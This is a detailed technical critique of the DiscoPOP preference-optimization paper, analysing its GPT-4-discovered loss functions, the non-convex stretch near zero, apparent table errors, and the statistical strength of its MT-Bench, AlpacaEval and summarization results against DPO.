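| DBAQL | v L(βρ/0.9) + (1 − v) E(0.9βρ), with v = σ(variance of ρ) | about 3.8 |
| PFL | ½ L(ρ) if the policy prefers the chosen answer, otherwise 2 H(ρ) | almost no push at 24 |

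CELL mixes the same logistic and exponential losses as DiscoPOP but always weights them equally, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the modulation. If the exponential loss were useful in itself, CELL should do about as well as DiscoPOP. Because of the modulation, DiscoPOP puts less relative weight on misranked pairs than DPO does, whereas CELL puts more.

The three losses with "quantile" in their names are simpler than they sound. In AQL, the quantile can only vary between 0.495 and 0.505, and multiplying by β makes even that variation negligible. In effect, AQL shifts gradually from the logistic loss on misranked pairs to the hinge loss on well-ranked ones.

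AQFL, the Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss, uses the same two losses but weights them by a magnitude, the distance between ρ and a reference point m. The logistic loss always gets at least half the weight, and it gets 95% at a distance of 30. m is roughly the spread of ρ in the batch times the share of misranked pairs. The batch is only the two pairs on one GPU, so m is near zero when the policy clearly ranks both correctly and rises sharply when it gets one wrong. The paper's formula for m has a bracket in the wrong place compared with the code.

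In DBAQL, the Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss, GPT-4's code computes a moving quantile but never uses it. The mix depends only on the variance of ρ within the batch. If the values of ρ for the two pairs in a batch differ by 4, the variance is 8 and the logistic loss gets 99.97% of the weight. After the first few updates, DBAQL is therefore almost the same as DPO with β raised from 0.05 to 0.056. It had the highest MT-Bench score in the catalogue, but noise in that score is a better explanation than dynamic blending.

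PFL, the Policy Focused Loss, is the outlier. GPT-4 left β out of the code, so the loss acts on ρ directly, as if β were 1 instead of 0.05. Lu and colleagues point this out in their appendix, but the formula in their main list of losses still has βρ. The omission makes the gradient shrink early: the hinge part has none once ρ reaches 1, and the logistic part has very little once ρ reaches 5. PFL also chooses between its two parts based on which answer is more probable under the policy, without reference to the starting model. A long chosen answer paired with a short rejected one can therefore count as an error even after ρ has become clearly positive.

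PADLL is the closest to DiscoPOP in its effect, although it contains no exponential loss. Its overall factor of 0.9 hardly matters under AdamW, so in practice it is DPO with every misranked pair at half weight, which doubles the relative weight of well-ranked pairs. DiscoPOP multiplies the weight of well-ranked pairs by 1 + exp(−βρ), which is close to 2 for small positive ρ and falls towards 1 for large ρ. The two losses that Lu and colleagues judged most consistent therefore both give well-ranked pairs more relative weight than DPO does, and PADLL does so more strongly.

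PADLL and DiscoPOP differ in how they change weights at ρ = 0. PADLL's loss doubles abruptly from 0.31 to 0.62 as ρ rises past zero, but this jump adds nothing to the gradient because the code picks the weight with a yes-or-no comparison, which has no slope. DiscoPOP uses a sigmoid instead, and its slope is included in the gradient.

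## Why the loss is not convex, and what that does in training

The logistic and exponential losses in DiscoPOP both fall steadily as ρ rises, but their blend rises for a short stretch around ρ = 0. This happens because the exponential loss is always higher than the logistic loss, and the modulation shifts weight from the logistic to the exponential over that stretch. Between ρ = −2.37 and ρ = 1.44, the exponential loss falls from 1.13 to 0.93 and the logistic loss from 0.75 to 0.66, but the exponential loss's share of the blend grows from 9% to 81%, so the blend rises from 0.786 to 0.878. β and τ are both 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

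### The slope, term by term

Write x for βρ, w for the modulation weight σ(x/τ), and L and E for the logistic and exponential losses. The earlier form of the loss, DPO plus an extra charge, is then:

loss = L(x) + w × [ E(x) − L(x) ]

The slope of L is −σ(−x), and the slope of E is −exp(−x). The weight also changes with x. A sigmoid has the slope σ(1 − σ), and dividing x by τ inside it multiplies that slope by 1/τ, so the slope of w is w(1 − w)/τ. The product rule then gives

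slope = −(1 − w) σ(−x) − w exp(−x) + (w(1 − w)/τ) × [ exp(−x) − log(1 + exp(−x)) ]

The first two terms are the weighted average of the slopes of the two losses, and they are always negative. The third term comes from the changing weight and is always positive. At ρ = 0, where w is one half, the sum is

−0.25 − 0.5 + (0.25/0.05) × (1 − 0.693) = +0.78

DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5. The next table splits the slope in this way at several values of ρ.

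| ρ | From the two losses | From the changing weight | DiscoPOP slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.62 | 0.00 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| −5 | −0.57 | +0.06 | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| −2.37 | −0.58 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 0 | −0.75 | +1.53 | +0.78 | −0.50 |
| 1.44 | −0.84 | +0.84 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 5 | −0.78 | +0.03 | −0.75 | −0.44 |
| 10 | −0.61 | 0.00 | −0.61 | −0.38 |

The slope of a convex loss never decreases. DiscoPOP's slope drops from +0.82 near ρ = −0.3 to −0.75 near ρ = 4.8, so the loss is not convex on that stretch. DiscoPOP is unusual because its loss rises with ρ over part of the range, which pushes pairs there the wrong way in training. The Savage loss is not convex either, but it falls everywhere and so never does this.

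The rise depends on a constant that would not matter in either loss alone, because adding a fixed number to a loss does not change its slope and so does not change training. If GPT-4's code had subtracted 0.307 from the exponential loss, the two losses would have been equal at ρ = 0, the slope there would have been −0.75, and the blend would have fallen everywhere. A larger τ also weakens the third term, and any τ above about 0.10 makes the slope at zero negative. GPT-4's comments in the code do not mention the rise, and it looks more like a side effect of mixing two losses with different values than a deliberate choice.

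### What "negative gradients" means

Lu and colleagues call it surprising that the function has "a non-convex segment and negative gradients at the starting point ρ=0". But by their formula, the gradient of the loss at that point is positive. A negative gradient would not be surprising, since DPO's loss has one at every ρ.

Lu and colleagues' plots agree with the formula. One set shows the gradients of DPO and DiscoPOP for nine values of β, and in the conference version the vertical axis for β = 1 is labeled from −1.0 to 0.5. DPO's gradient is never above zero, so the positive part of the axis must be there for DiscoPOP. "Negative" most likely describes the effect on ρ, which decreases where the slope is positive.

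### Locating the dip and the hill

The slope is zero at two points. At the first, the loss has a local minimum, or dip, of 0.786. At the second, it has a local maximum, or hilltop, of 0.878. Lu and colleagues give these positions as −2.3714 and 1.44012 on a scale they label βρ. Their loss values come out right only if the two numbers are values of ρ at β = 0.05:

| Printed position | Read as | Modulation weight | Logistic loss | Exponential loss | Blend | Printed loss |
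|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3714 | ρ | 0.085 | 0.754 | 1.126 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| −2.3714 | βρ | 0.000 | 2.461 | 10.712 | 2.461 | 0.786 |
| 1.44012 | ρ | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 1.44012 | βρ | 1.000 | 0.213 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.878 |

The turning points are at βρ = −0.119 and βρ = 0.072 for any β, so their positions in ρ change with β.

The check also shows that the turning points fit the formula in GPT-4's code and the later version of the paper, not the one in an earlier version. In that earlier version, Lu and colleagues printed the modulation weight as σ(ρ/τ), without β. That weight would switch twenty times faster than the one in the code, and the slope at zero would be about +30.

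Both features are small. At ρ = −2.37, the policy's implied probability that the chosen answer wins is 0.47. If the whole change came from a 200-token rejected answer, each of its tokens would be about 1.2% more likely than under the reference model.

A pair starts at ρ = 0 with a loss of 0.847. Moving right, it has to go well past the hilltop, to ρ = 3.1, before its loss is back at that level, and past about 4.8 before its loss is lower than at the bottom of the dip. From there the loss keeps falling towards zero, so the dip is only a local minimum.

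### The first update

Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so the loss has the same slope, +0.78, for all 128 pairs in the first batch. The gradient for that batch is DPO's gradient multiplied by −1.57, so the first update raises the probability of the *rejected* answers relative to the chosen ones. AdamW largely cancels the difference in scale, which makes this update roughly the reverse of DPO's.

The curvature at zero also has the wrong sign, at −4.4 compared with +0.25 for DPO. In Tang and colleagues' expansion, this curvature keeps pairs close to the reference model for the other losses, but for DiscoPOP it pushes them away. The expansion approximates DiscoPOP reasonably well only when ρ is within about one unit of zero, because the modulation weight curves so sharply.

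Tang and colleagues relate their requirement of a downward slope at zero to Bayes consistency. A loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing it gives ρ the sign that agrees with the majority of raters. The requirement was derived for convex losses, and DiscoPOP is Bayes consistent even though it doesn't slope downward at zero. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when ρ favours A by 15.6 under DiscoPOP and by 8.1 under DPO. DiscoPOP's minimum is on the correct side of zero, and the only difficulty is that training starts on a slope leading away from it.

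When raters are evenly split, DPO's average loss is lowest at ρ = 0, which is the sensible answer. DiscoPOP's average loss has a peak at 0 and two equally low points at ρ = 9.6 and ρ = −9.6, so minimizing it gives the policy a preference that the raters do not have.

### How training can still get past the hill

If a model trained on a single pair in very small steps, ρ would fall from 0 to −2.37 and stay there. Real runs do better, since DiscoPOP models score about as well as DPO models. Lu and colleagues do not trace ρ through the first updates, so the following explanation is an inference from the formula and the training settings.

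A pair's ρ changes mostly through updates on other pairs, so it is misleading to picture the pair rolling into a dip in the loss. In the dialogue runs, each pair contributes to only two of the roughly 100 updates. The other updates change its ρ because all pairs share the same parameters. Only the pairs in the first batch are at exactly ρ = 0 when they are first used.

Those by-products raise ρ for some pairs and lower it for others. For instance, an update that makes 128 rejected answers more likely might also favour long answers or a certain way of opening, which raises ρ for other pairs whose chosen answers have these features. The values of ρ therefore spread out as soon as training begins, even if their average falls.

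The spread matters because DiscoPOP pushes ρ down only between −2.37 and 1.44, and pushes it up everywhere else. If the values of ρ follow a bell curve centred on zero, the two pushes cancel on average at a standard deviation of about 3, and any wider spread makes the average push upward. If the curve is centred on the bottom of the dip, they cancel at a slightly smaller spread. By the end of the DPO run on the same SFT model and data described earlier, the average ρ on held-out pairs was about 34, so the spread probably reaches 3 within the first several updates. This is only a rough guide, because averaging the slopes leaves out differences in the direction in which pairs move the parameters.

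Step size may help too. With small enough steps, gradient descent can only go downhill, but in practice a pair with long answers can move several units of ρ in one update. The film-review runs used a learning rate of 5e-5, a hundred times the rate in the dialogue runs, on the much smaller model GPT-2. They also used warm-up, which starts the learning rate low and raises it gradually, so the updates were smallest at the start, when the push is most likely to be backward.

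On this account, the rise delays DiscoPOP by a few updates at the start of training. It should matter more in short runs, and it would matter most if something kept the values of ρ bunched near zero.

### Preference accuracy

The dip would explain why DiscoPOP had the worst preference accuracy of the four losses whose training curves Lu and colleagues plot. A pair at ρ = −2.37 counts as an error even though the policy barely favours the wrong answer, and DiscoPOP gives it no push to change. Another possible cause is that DiscoPOP puts less relative weight on misranked pairs than DPO does. But PADLL, which puts still less weight on them and has no backward push, was more accurate. This suggests that the dip is the cause, though the comparison rests on one training run per loss, and Lu and colleagues do not report how much final accuracy varies between runs.

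Low accuracy did not lead to a low MT-Bench score. This could be because many of the extra errors were pairs with ρ just below zero, where a small shift in ρ changes the accuracy but has almost no effect on the answers the model writes.

### Does the dip catch mislabeled pairs?

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip might be useful. They hypothesize that it "could catch noisy or incorrect data points", so that the policy does not learn from them. To test this, they looked at the training pairs of the film-review task, in which a model learns to write positive reviews. A separate classifier had scored how positive each review was, as log p(positive) − log p(negative). When the gap between the two scores in a pair is small, the reviews are about equally positive and a wrong label is more likely.

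They sorted the pairs by ρ into three regions and averaged the gap in each. The dip and the hilltop are the boundaries.

| Region | Share of pairs | Mean gap as printed | Mean gap with two rows swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the local minimum | 6.22% | 4.086 | 1.141 |
| Between the two turning points | 1.35% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Above the local maximum | 92.43% | 1.141 | 4.086 |
| Weighted average of the three | 100% | 1.322 | 3.861 |

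The paper gives the mean gap over all pairs as 3.861. The printed means for the regions, weighted by region size, do not average to that, but they do if the first and third are swapped. The confidence intervals support the swap. The interval around 4.086 is ±0.045, close to the ±0.043 for the full dataset, so that mean must come from a group of nearly the same size. The interval around 1.141 is ±0.065, which is too wide for a region with 92% of the data.

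The arithmetic would also work if the two percentages had been swapped instead. But the trained model would then misrank 92% of its own training pairs, which is hard to believe if it had learned the task. A mix-up of the means is much more likely.

The earlier version of the paper has neither the table nor the hypothesis. Lu and colleagues give the same numbers in the table in the NeurIPS version and the latest version, so the apparent error is in both.

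With the printed numbers, pairs between the turning points look like close calls compared with the pairs below them. The swap removes that contrast. The mean gap is 0.981 between the turning points and 1.141 below them, and the confidence intervals overlap. The printed p-value of 4.29% belongs to this comparison, whereas the other comparisons have p-values under 0.01%. If labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, a pair with a gap of 0.981 would have the wrong label about 27% of the time, a pair with a gap of 1.141 about 24%, and a pair with a gap of 4.086 under 2%.

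The pairs that the model ranks correctly by more than a tiny margin are mostly clear choices, and the rest are mostly close calls. Any reasonable loss would produce this pattern, because close calls are hard to learn. To attribute the pattern to the dip, Lu and colleagues would have needed the same table for a model trained with DPO, which they do not give.

The regions are also an odd choice for this purpose, because the boundary at −2.37 is the lowest point of the dip, and pairs caught in the dip would gather on both sides of it. One could instead count everything to the left of the hilltop as part of the dip, since the slope on that whole side leads towards −2.37. That group contains 7.57% of the pairs and has a mean gap of 1.11. This version of the hypothesis fits the corrected numbers best, but more than four-fifths of the group lies below the minimum. DiscoPOP pushes almost as hard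 as DPO there, so the policy is still trained on those pairs rather than shielded from them.

There is also some doubt about what the 1.35% counts. The plot that goes with the table shows βρ, and the table labels its boundaries as βρ. If Lu and colleagues sorted the pairs by βρ, the middle region runs from ρ = −47 to ρ = 29 (at β = 0.05), which is far wider than the stretch between the turning points. The share of pairs on that stretch would then be at most 1.35%. On either reading, few pairs were there after training, which fits the explanation above of how training gets past the hill. It also means that the dip can affect very few pairs at the end of training.

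### Curriculum, randomness or side effect

In one sentence of the main text, Lu and colleagues also suggest that the non-convex segment might help by "introducing a curriculum or for stochasticity". They test neither possibility.

DiscoPOP could act like a curriculum, which presents easy examples before hard ones, without reordering the data. Pairs that benefit from updates on other pairs would clear the hilltop early and get the full push, while pairs in the dip would get almost none until the policy had improved enough to lift them out. Two passes through the data give this little time to happen, though the idea is reasonable. A pair that is in the dip on the first pass is seen only once more, after the cosine schedule has lowered the learning rate. DiscoPOP also pushes pairs between the dip and the hilltop backward, whereas a curriculum would leave hard pairs alone at first.

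The loss is deterministic, but it can magnify randomness already present in training, because it pushes pairs just to either side of its local maximum in opposite directions. Small differences in the order of the data could then lead to larger differences between runs. Noise sometimes helps neural networks avoid poor solutions, but here it would also make single runs less reliable, and the search scored each candidate on a single run.

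Later work has cited DiscoPOP as support for non-convex losses in general. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, write that such losses "have proven effective in the past for preference alignment" and give the losses from the DiscoPOP search as the example. They did not test DiscoPOP, and their own method, SquaredPO, is non-convex in a different way. They keep DPO's outer logistic loss but replace the KL divergence in the objective behind DPO with a different measure of distance, built from a function that need not be convex. In effect, SquaredPO uses a separate β for each answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely relative to the reference model. This is meant to stop the chosen and rejected answers from both losing probability. At the start of training, each β equals DPO's, and the first update is the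 same as DPO's. SquaredPO has no equivalent of DiscoPOP's backward push.

DiscoPOP's results show that a loss with a non-convex stretch can train a good model. They do not show that the stretch helps, because the blend also changes how much weight each pair gets, and no published comparison separates the two effects. An experiment could separate them with one extra word of code, PyTorch's `detach`, which makes the gradient calculation treat a quantity as a constant. Applying it to the modulation weight would remove the third term of the slope but leave the mix of the two losses unchanged. The slope at ρ = 0 would then be −0.75, with no dip and no hill. If models trained that way did as well as DiscoPOP's or better, the non-convex stretch would be harmless or slightly harmful.

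## Results on the dialogue benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Lu and colleagues compared their dialogue models on MT-Bench, which had provided the fitness scores during the search, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search had not used. DiscoPOP, listed in the results as LRML, scored higher than DPO on both, but the lead is small. On three of the five measures, it is smaller than the gap between two models trained with DPO on the same data.

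### MT-Bench

The last column converts each score into the sum of GPT-4's grades on the 160 answers and gives the difference from DPO.

| Loss | MT-Bench score | Points relative to DPO, out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | +14.5 |
| AQL | 7.953 | +10.5 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | +8.5 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | +7 |
| CELL | 7.925 | +6 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | +4.5 |
| PFL | 7.900 | +2 |
| DPO | 7.888 | 0 |
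| SLiC | 7.881 | −1 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | about −12 |
| KTO | 7.603 | −45.5 |

The two DPO baselines are a model that Lu and colleagues trained themselves and Zephyr 7B Gemma, the Hugging Face chat model whose recipe they borrowed. Both used the same SFT model, preference data and learning rate, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma*. Sakana AI also released a DiscoPOP model, which was trained identically to Zephyr 7B Gemma except for the loss, according to its description, reposted in Ollama's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*. Zephyr 7B Gemma is therefore as fair a baseline as the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained.

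LRML scores 4.5 points higher in total than the first DPO model, or about one extra point for every 36 answers. The two DPO models use the same loss, but their totals differ by about 12 points, or 0.078 on the usual scale.

The search log contains a third score for what is practically DPO, the 7.709 of GPT-4's first proposal. The three scores average 7.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. LRML's lead of 0.028 is less than a third of that deviation. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the noise, but the lead would be hard to distinguish from chance even if the true standard deviation were half as large.

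All seven discovered losses beat DPO, but selection could explain this. Lu and colleagues picked the seven from about 100 losses because of their high MT-Bench scores, and the best of many noisy scores will look good even if no loss is better than DPO. Suppose 30 of the 100 were exactly as good as DPO, with scores spread around 7.80 as above, and the rest were too weak to compete. The best score would then average about 7.98, and the seventh-best about 7.87. The actual scores were 7.978 and 7.900.

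### How AlpacaEval works

In AlpacaEval 2.0, a model answers 805 instructions, though Lu and colleagues give the number as 841, each in a single turn. The instructions come from several public datasets, and AlpacaEval's developers caution that they may not represent advanced use. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, sees each answer next to one from a baseline model, in random order, and picks the better one by producing a single token. The benchmark scores each comparison by the probability the judge gives to the model's answer, so a close call might count as 0.55 of a win. The win rate is the average of these scores.

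The usual baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, which Lu and colleagues call GPT-4 in their results. A model as good as the baseline would have a win rate of 50%. They also ran a comparison with the SFT model as the baseline, to measure how much preference training improved the model it started from. The models sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by giving models an extra instruction about length. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 64.3% against its own standard answers when it was asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

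They corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ )

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of d. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The coefficient φ sets how much length affects the judge's preference for this model. In the last term, γ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the result. Dubois and colleagues estimated γ once from all the models on the leaderboard, and θ, φ and ψ separately for each model.

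The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with d set to zero. In an invented case, θ = −1.8, φ = 0.8, the instruction is of average difficulty (γ = 0) and the answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The regression predicts an 8% chance of winning, which rises to 14% without the length term.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range in the experiment above to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Length still has some effect after the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length its instructions called for. That range is about three times LRML's lead over DPO on the same measure.

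### AlpacaEval results

All figures are percentages, with the standard errors that Lu and colleagues report. LC stands for length-controlled.

| Loss | Win rate vs GPT-4 | Win rate vs SFT | LC vs GPT-4 | LC vs SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 |
| DPO, official model | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 75.75 ± 1.31 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 |
| SLiC | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 75.05 ± 1.34 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 59.67 ± 0.42 |
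| KTO | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 78.81 ± 1.25 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 62.76 ± 0.31 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 79.27 ± 1.24 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
| PADLL | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 81.10 ± 1.21 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 |
| AQFL | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 79.32 ± 1.23 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 64.41 ± 0.34 |
| AQL | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 76.34 ± 1.30 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 60.94 ± 0.36 |
| CELL | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 71.75 ± 1.39 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 57.48 ± 0.34 |
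| DBAQL | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 72.06 ± 1.42 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 |
| PFL | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 68.27 ± 1.44 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 56.14 ± 0.43 |

Every model clearly beat the SFT model, so preference training helped with every loss. Part of the improvement is due to length, since controlling for length lowers the win rates against the SFT model by 12 to 18 points. This suggests that preference training made the answers longer. Controlling for length raises the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so the answers were probably still shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's.

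PADLL, AQFL and LRML take the top three places in all four columns. PADLL has the highest raw win rates, AQFL the highest length-controlled rate against GPT-4, and LRML the highest length-controlled rate against the SFT model. The four columns are not independent tests, because each loss's four scores come from the same trained model, and a training run that happened to go well would raise all of them.

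The size of LRML's leads can be judged against the combined standard error of the two scores being compared. On the raw win rate against GPT-4, LRML leads DPO by 13.21 − 11.23 = 1.98 points. The combined standard error is √(1.02² + 0.97²) = 1.41, so the lead is 1.4 standard errors. By a common rule of thumb, differences below about two standard errors are compatible with chance. The table gives each difference in percentage points, with the number of standard errors in brackets.

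| Measure | LRML minus DPO | LRML minus official DPO | Gap between the two DPO models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate vs GPT-4 | 1.98 (1.4) | 1.22 (0.9) | 0.76 (0.5) |
| LC vs GPT-4 | 1.97 (2.1) | 0.05 (0.1) | 1.92 (2.0) |
| Win rate vs SFT | 0.55 (0.3) | 3.52 (2.0) | 2.97 (1.6) |
| LC vs SFT | 1.84 (4.2) | 5.30 (10.2) | 3.46 (6.8) |

LRML is ahead of both DPO models on every measure, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which DPO model it is compared with. On the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, LRML leads one by two points and is about level with the other. The last row is weaker evidence for LRML than it looks, because its final column shows that the two DPO models, which share the same loss, are 6.8 standard errors apart. A gap that large would almost never occur if the printed errors covered all the relevant sources of chance.

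### What the standard errors leave out

AlpacaEval calculates the standard error from how much the judge's preferences vary across instructions. The standard error estimates how much the win rate might change with a different sample of similar instructions. It does not account for variation from retraining the model with the data in another order or from sampling new answers. AlpacaEval's developers warn that sampling can slightly change a model's result when they evaluate it again.

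Only repeat training runs could measure the remaining variation. Lu and colleagues describe training one model per loss on the dialogue task and mention no repeats. The two DPO models come closest to a repeat, but differences in software or hardware could explain part of the gap between them.

Another problem is that the errors on the length-controlled rates are much smaller than those on the raw rates (0.32 against 1.24 for LRML in the comparison with the SFT model), even though both come from the same judgments. This is probably because the length-controlled rate averages the regression's predictions, which vary less from one instruction to the next than the judge's actual preferences do. The spread of the predictions doesn't measure how accurately the regression estimated θ, φ and ψ.

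Lu and colleagues' summarization test supports this explanation. They left out the instruction term there, so the regression predicts the same probability for every prompt when the length difference is set to zero. Because the predictions don't vary, every length-controlled standard error in that test appears as 0.00, although 694 summaries are too few to measure a win rate that precisely. If the true errors on the length-controlled rates are about as large as those on the raw rates, LRML's 1.84-point lead over DPO in the last row is about one standard error, not 4.2.

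Combining the errors as above works against LRML because it treats the two models as if they had answered different instructions, when they answered the same ones. A paired test, which AlpacaEval's developers use to compare models, would cancel out some of the variation between instructions and could make a given lead more significant. But it requires the judge's individual preferences, and Lu and colleagues report only averages. It also wouldn't address the variation between training runs.

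That variation may be larger than the two DPO models suggest. DBAQL, the top scorer on MT-Bench, has the lowest length-controlled win rate against the SFT model, nine points below DPO's. Yet its loss is nearly identical to DPO's after the first few updates. Either those few updates strongly affect the final model, or models trained with nearly identical losses can differ by nine points by chance.

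Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, list noise and prohibitive cost among the difficulties of evaluating preference losses on language models, and use simpler simulated tasks instead. Jakob Foerster co-wrote both that paper and the DiscoPOP paper.

### The comparison with a fixed mix

CELL, which mixes DiscoPOP's two losses equally, is the control for the modulation weight. CELL scored slightly higher than DiscoPOP on MT-Bench, by 1.5 points out of 1,600. On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP's raw win rate was higher than CELL's by 2.9 points against GPT-4 and 7.5 points against the SFT model, or 2.1 and 4.0 standard errors. The 7.5-point gap is two and a half times the gap between the two DPO models on that measure.

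This is better evidence than anything in the comparison with DPO, and it fits the formulas, since only CELL applies the exponential loss to badly misranked pairs. CELL also did worse than DPO, so adding the exponential loss is not enough to improve a model. DBAQL's loss is very close to DPO's, but its win rate against the SFT model was 72.06%, close to CELL's 71.75%, so a poor run could explain CELL's score as well.

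### Choosing the winner after the test

AlpacaEval was a fresh test for the seven losses as a group, because Lu and colleagues had selected them on MT-Bench alone. Sakana AI describes it as a check against overfitting to MT-Bench and concludes that the results "generally hold up". For the group, they do not. All seven losses had beaten every human-designed baseline on MT-Bench, but on AlpacaEval their average is no better than that of the four baselines:

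- The average win rate against GPT-4 is 11.6% for both groups. With length control, it is 13.3% for the discovered losses and 13.6% for the baselines.
- Against the SFT model, the discovered losses average 75.4% and the baselines 77.1%. With length control, the averages are 60.4% and 61.4%.

A higher place on MT-Bench did not predict a higher place on AlpacaEval either. Across the seven losses, the rank correlation between the MT-Bench score and each of the four AlpacaEval measures ranges from −0.25 to 0.32. Correlations this weak are expected if the MT-Bench leads were mostly luck, which would not carry over to a new benchmark. However, a correlation across all seven losses can obscure a few that really are better, and PADLL, AQFL and LRML might be among them.

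But Lu and colleagues chose LRML as DiscoPOP partly based on these results. A loss that did well on AlpacaEval by chance was more likely to be chosen, so DiscoPOP's AlpacaEval scores probably overstate how good it is.

The two DPO models allow a rough estimate of how much chance raises the best of several scores. Their length-controlled win rates against the SFT model average 61.6%, and the gap between them implies a standard deviation between runs of about 2.4 points. If all seven discovered losses were only as good as DPO, the best of them would score about 64.9% on average. The actual best, LRML, scored 65.18%. The same calculation for the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 gives 15.6%, and the best loss on that measure, AQFL, scored 15.55%.

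The raw win rates leave more room for a real improvement. The two DPO models' win rates against GPT-4 differ by less than the reported error, so I use that error, about one point, as the standard deviation. If all seven losses were equally good, the best would then score about 13.0% by chance. PADLL scored 14.07%, while LRML, at 13.21%, was close to the chance figure.

These estimates treat LRML as the best of seven losses, but it ranked first on only one of the four measures, and Lu and colleagues also chose it for its unusual shape. Its scores are therefore probably less biased than the best score in each column.

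A new test would involve training several models with each loss and comparing their average scores, ideally on a benchmark not used to choose DiscoPOP. If the standard deviation between runs is about 1.4 points, an estimate based on the two DPO models' length-controlled win rates against GPT-4, a one-point difference would equal two standard errors with about 15 runs per loss. Testing DPO and DiscoPOP this way would take 15 hours of training on the same eight GPUs, less than a third of the search time.

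### The state-of-the-art claim

Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that their experiments demonstrate "the state-of-the-art performance of DiscoPOP". Sakana AI's announcement also describes state-of-the-art results on several tasks, better than DPO and other existing methods. The main dialogue evidence in the paper's introduction is a rise in win rate against GPT-4 from 11.23% with DPO to 13.21% with DiscoPOP. The difference is 1.4 standard errors, and the baseline is the weaker of the two DPO models on that measure.

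Lu and colleagues are more careful in the results section, where they write that the differences among LRML, PADLL and AQFL are "not significant", except for the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model, where LRML did best. This compares only the three discovered losses, so it doesn't show whether any of them is significantly better than DPO. The exception is also doubtful, because LRML leads AQFL by 0.77 points on that measure, which is 1.6 times the standard error calculated from the printed figures, and the printed standard errors are too small.

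The "state of the art" claim makes sense only as a comparison of losses under one fixed recipe. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, three months before the DiscoPOP paper appeared, Dubois and colleagues list a Mistral model trained with KTO at a length-controlled win rate of 29.7%, about twice LRML's. That model had a different starting point and different training data, so its higher score doesn't show which loss is better. Under the fixed recipe, LRML was compared with DPO, SLiC and KTO, all at settings chosen for DPO. Lu and colleagues left IPO out of the AlpacaEval comparison.

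## Results on summarization and sentiment control

Besides using AlpacaEval to test the models trained on the dialogue data, Lu and colleagues trained new models on two other tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing positive film reviews. Both tasks come from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. DiscoPOP, again listed as LRML, matched DPO on the summaries and did slightly better on the reviews.

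### The summarization task

The summarization data is named after TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), the label Reddit users put on a short summary of a long post. In one post, a 17-year-old about to leave for university regrets having been ungrateful to their parents and asks how to make it up to them. The model has to summarize this in a sentence or two. Each training pair contains two summaries of the same post, and a human rater chose the better one.

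Lu and colleagues used the first tenth of the dataset, about 8,000 pairs. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model as in the dialogue runs and kept the same settings, including a β of 0.05 and 128 pairs per update. Two passes over the data took about 125 updates.

Each trained model then summarized 694 test posts, stopping at the first line break or after 256 tokens. The paper's main text lists TL;DR as the source of these posts. The appendix lists the IMDb film-review data instead, which is almost certainly a mistake because that data contains no posts.

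GPT-4 compared each summary with either the one that the human rater had preferred or one written by the SFT model. The prompt came from *Direct Preference Optimization*, which gives two versions. The simple one asks which summary better covers the important points, and with it GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The other adds that a good summary is precise and concise. Against PPO, a reinforcement learning method, DPO won 47% of the time under the simple prompt, 54% under the concise prompt and 58% with human judges, so a few words in the prompt changed which method won. Lu and colleagues used the concise prompt, which is the better choice.

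### Win rates on summaries

All figures are percentages. LC again stands for length-controlled.

| Loss | Win rate vs preferred summary | LC vs preferred summary | Win rate vs SFT | LC vs SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.27 ± 1.07 | 82.82 | 54.38 ± 1.52 | 54.64 |
| SLiC | 83.02 ± 1.29 | 63.41 | 53.03 ± 1.52 | 54.11 |
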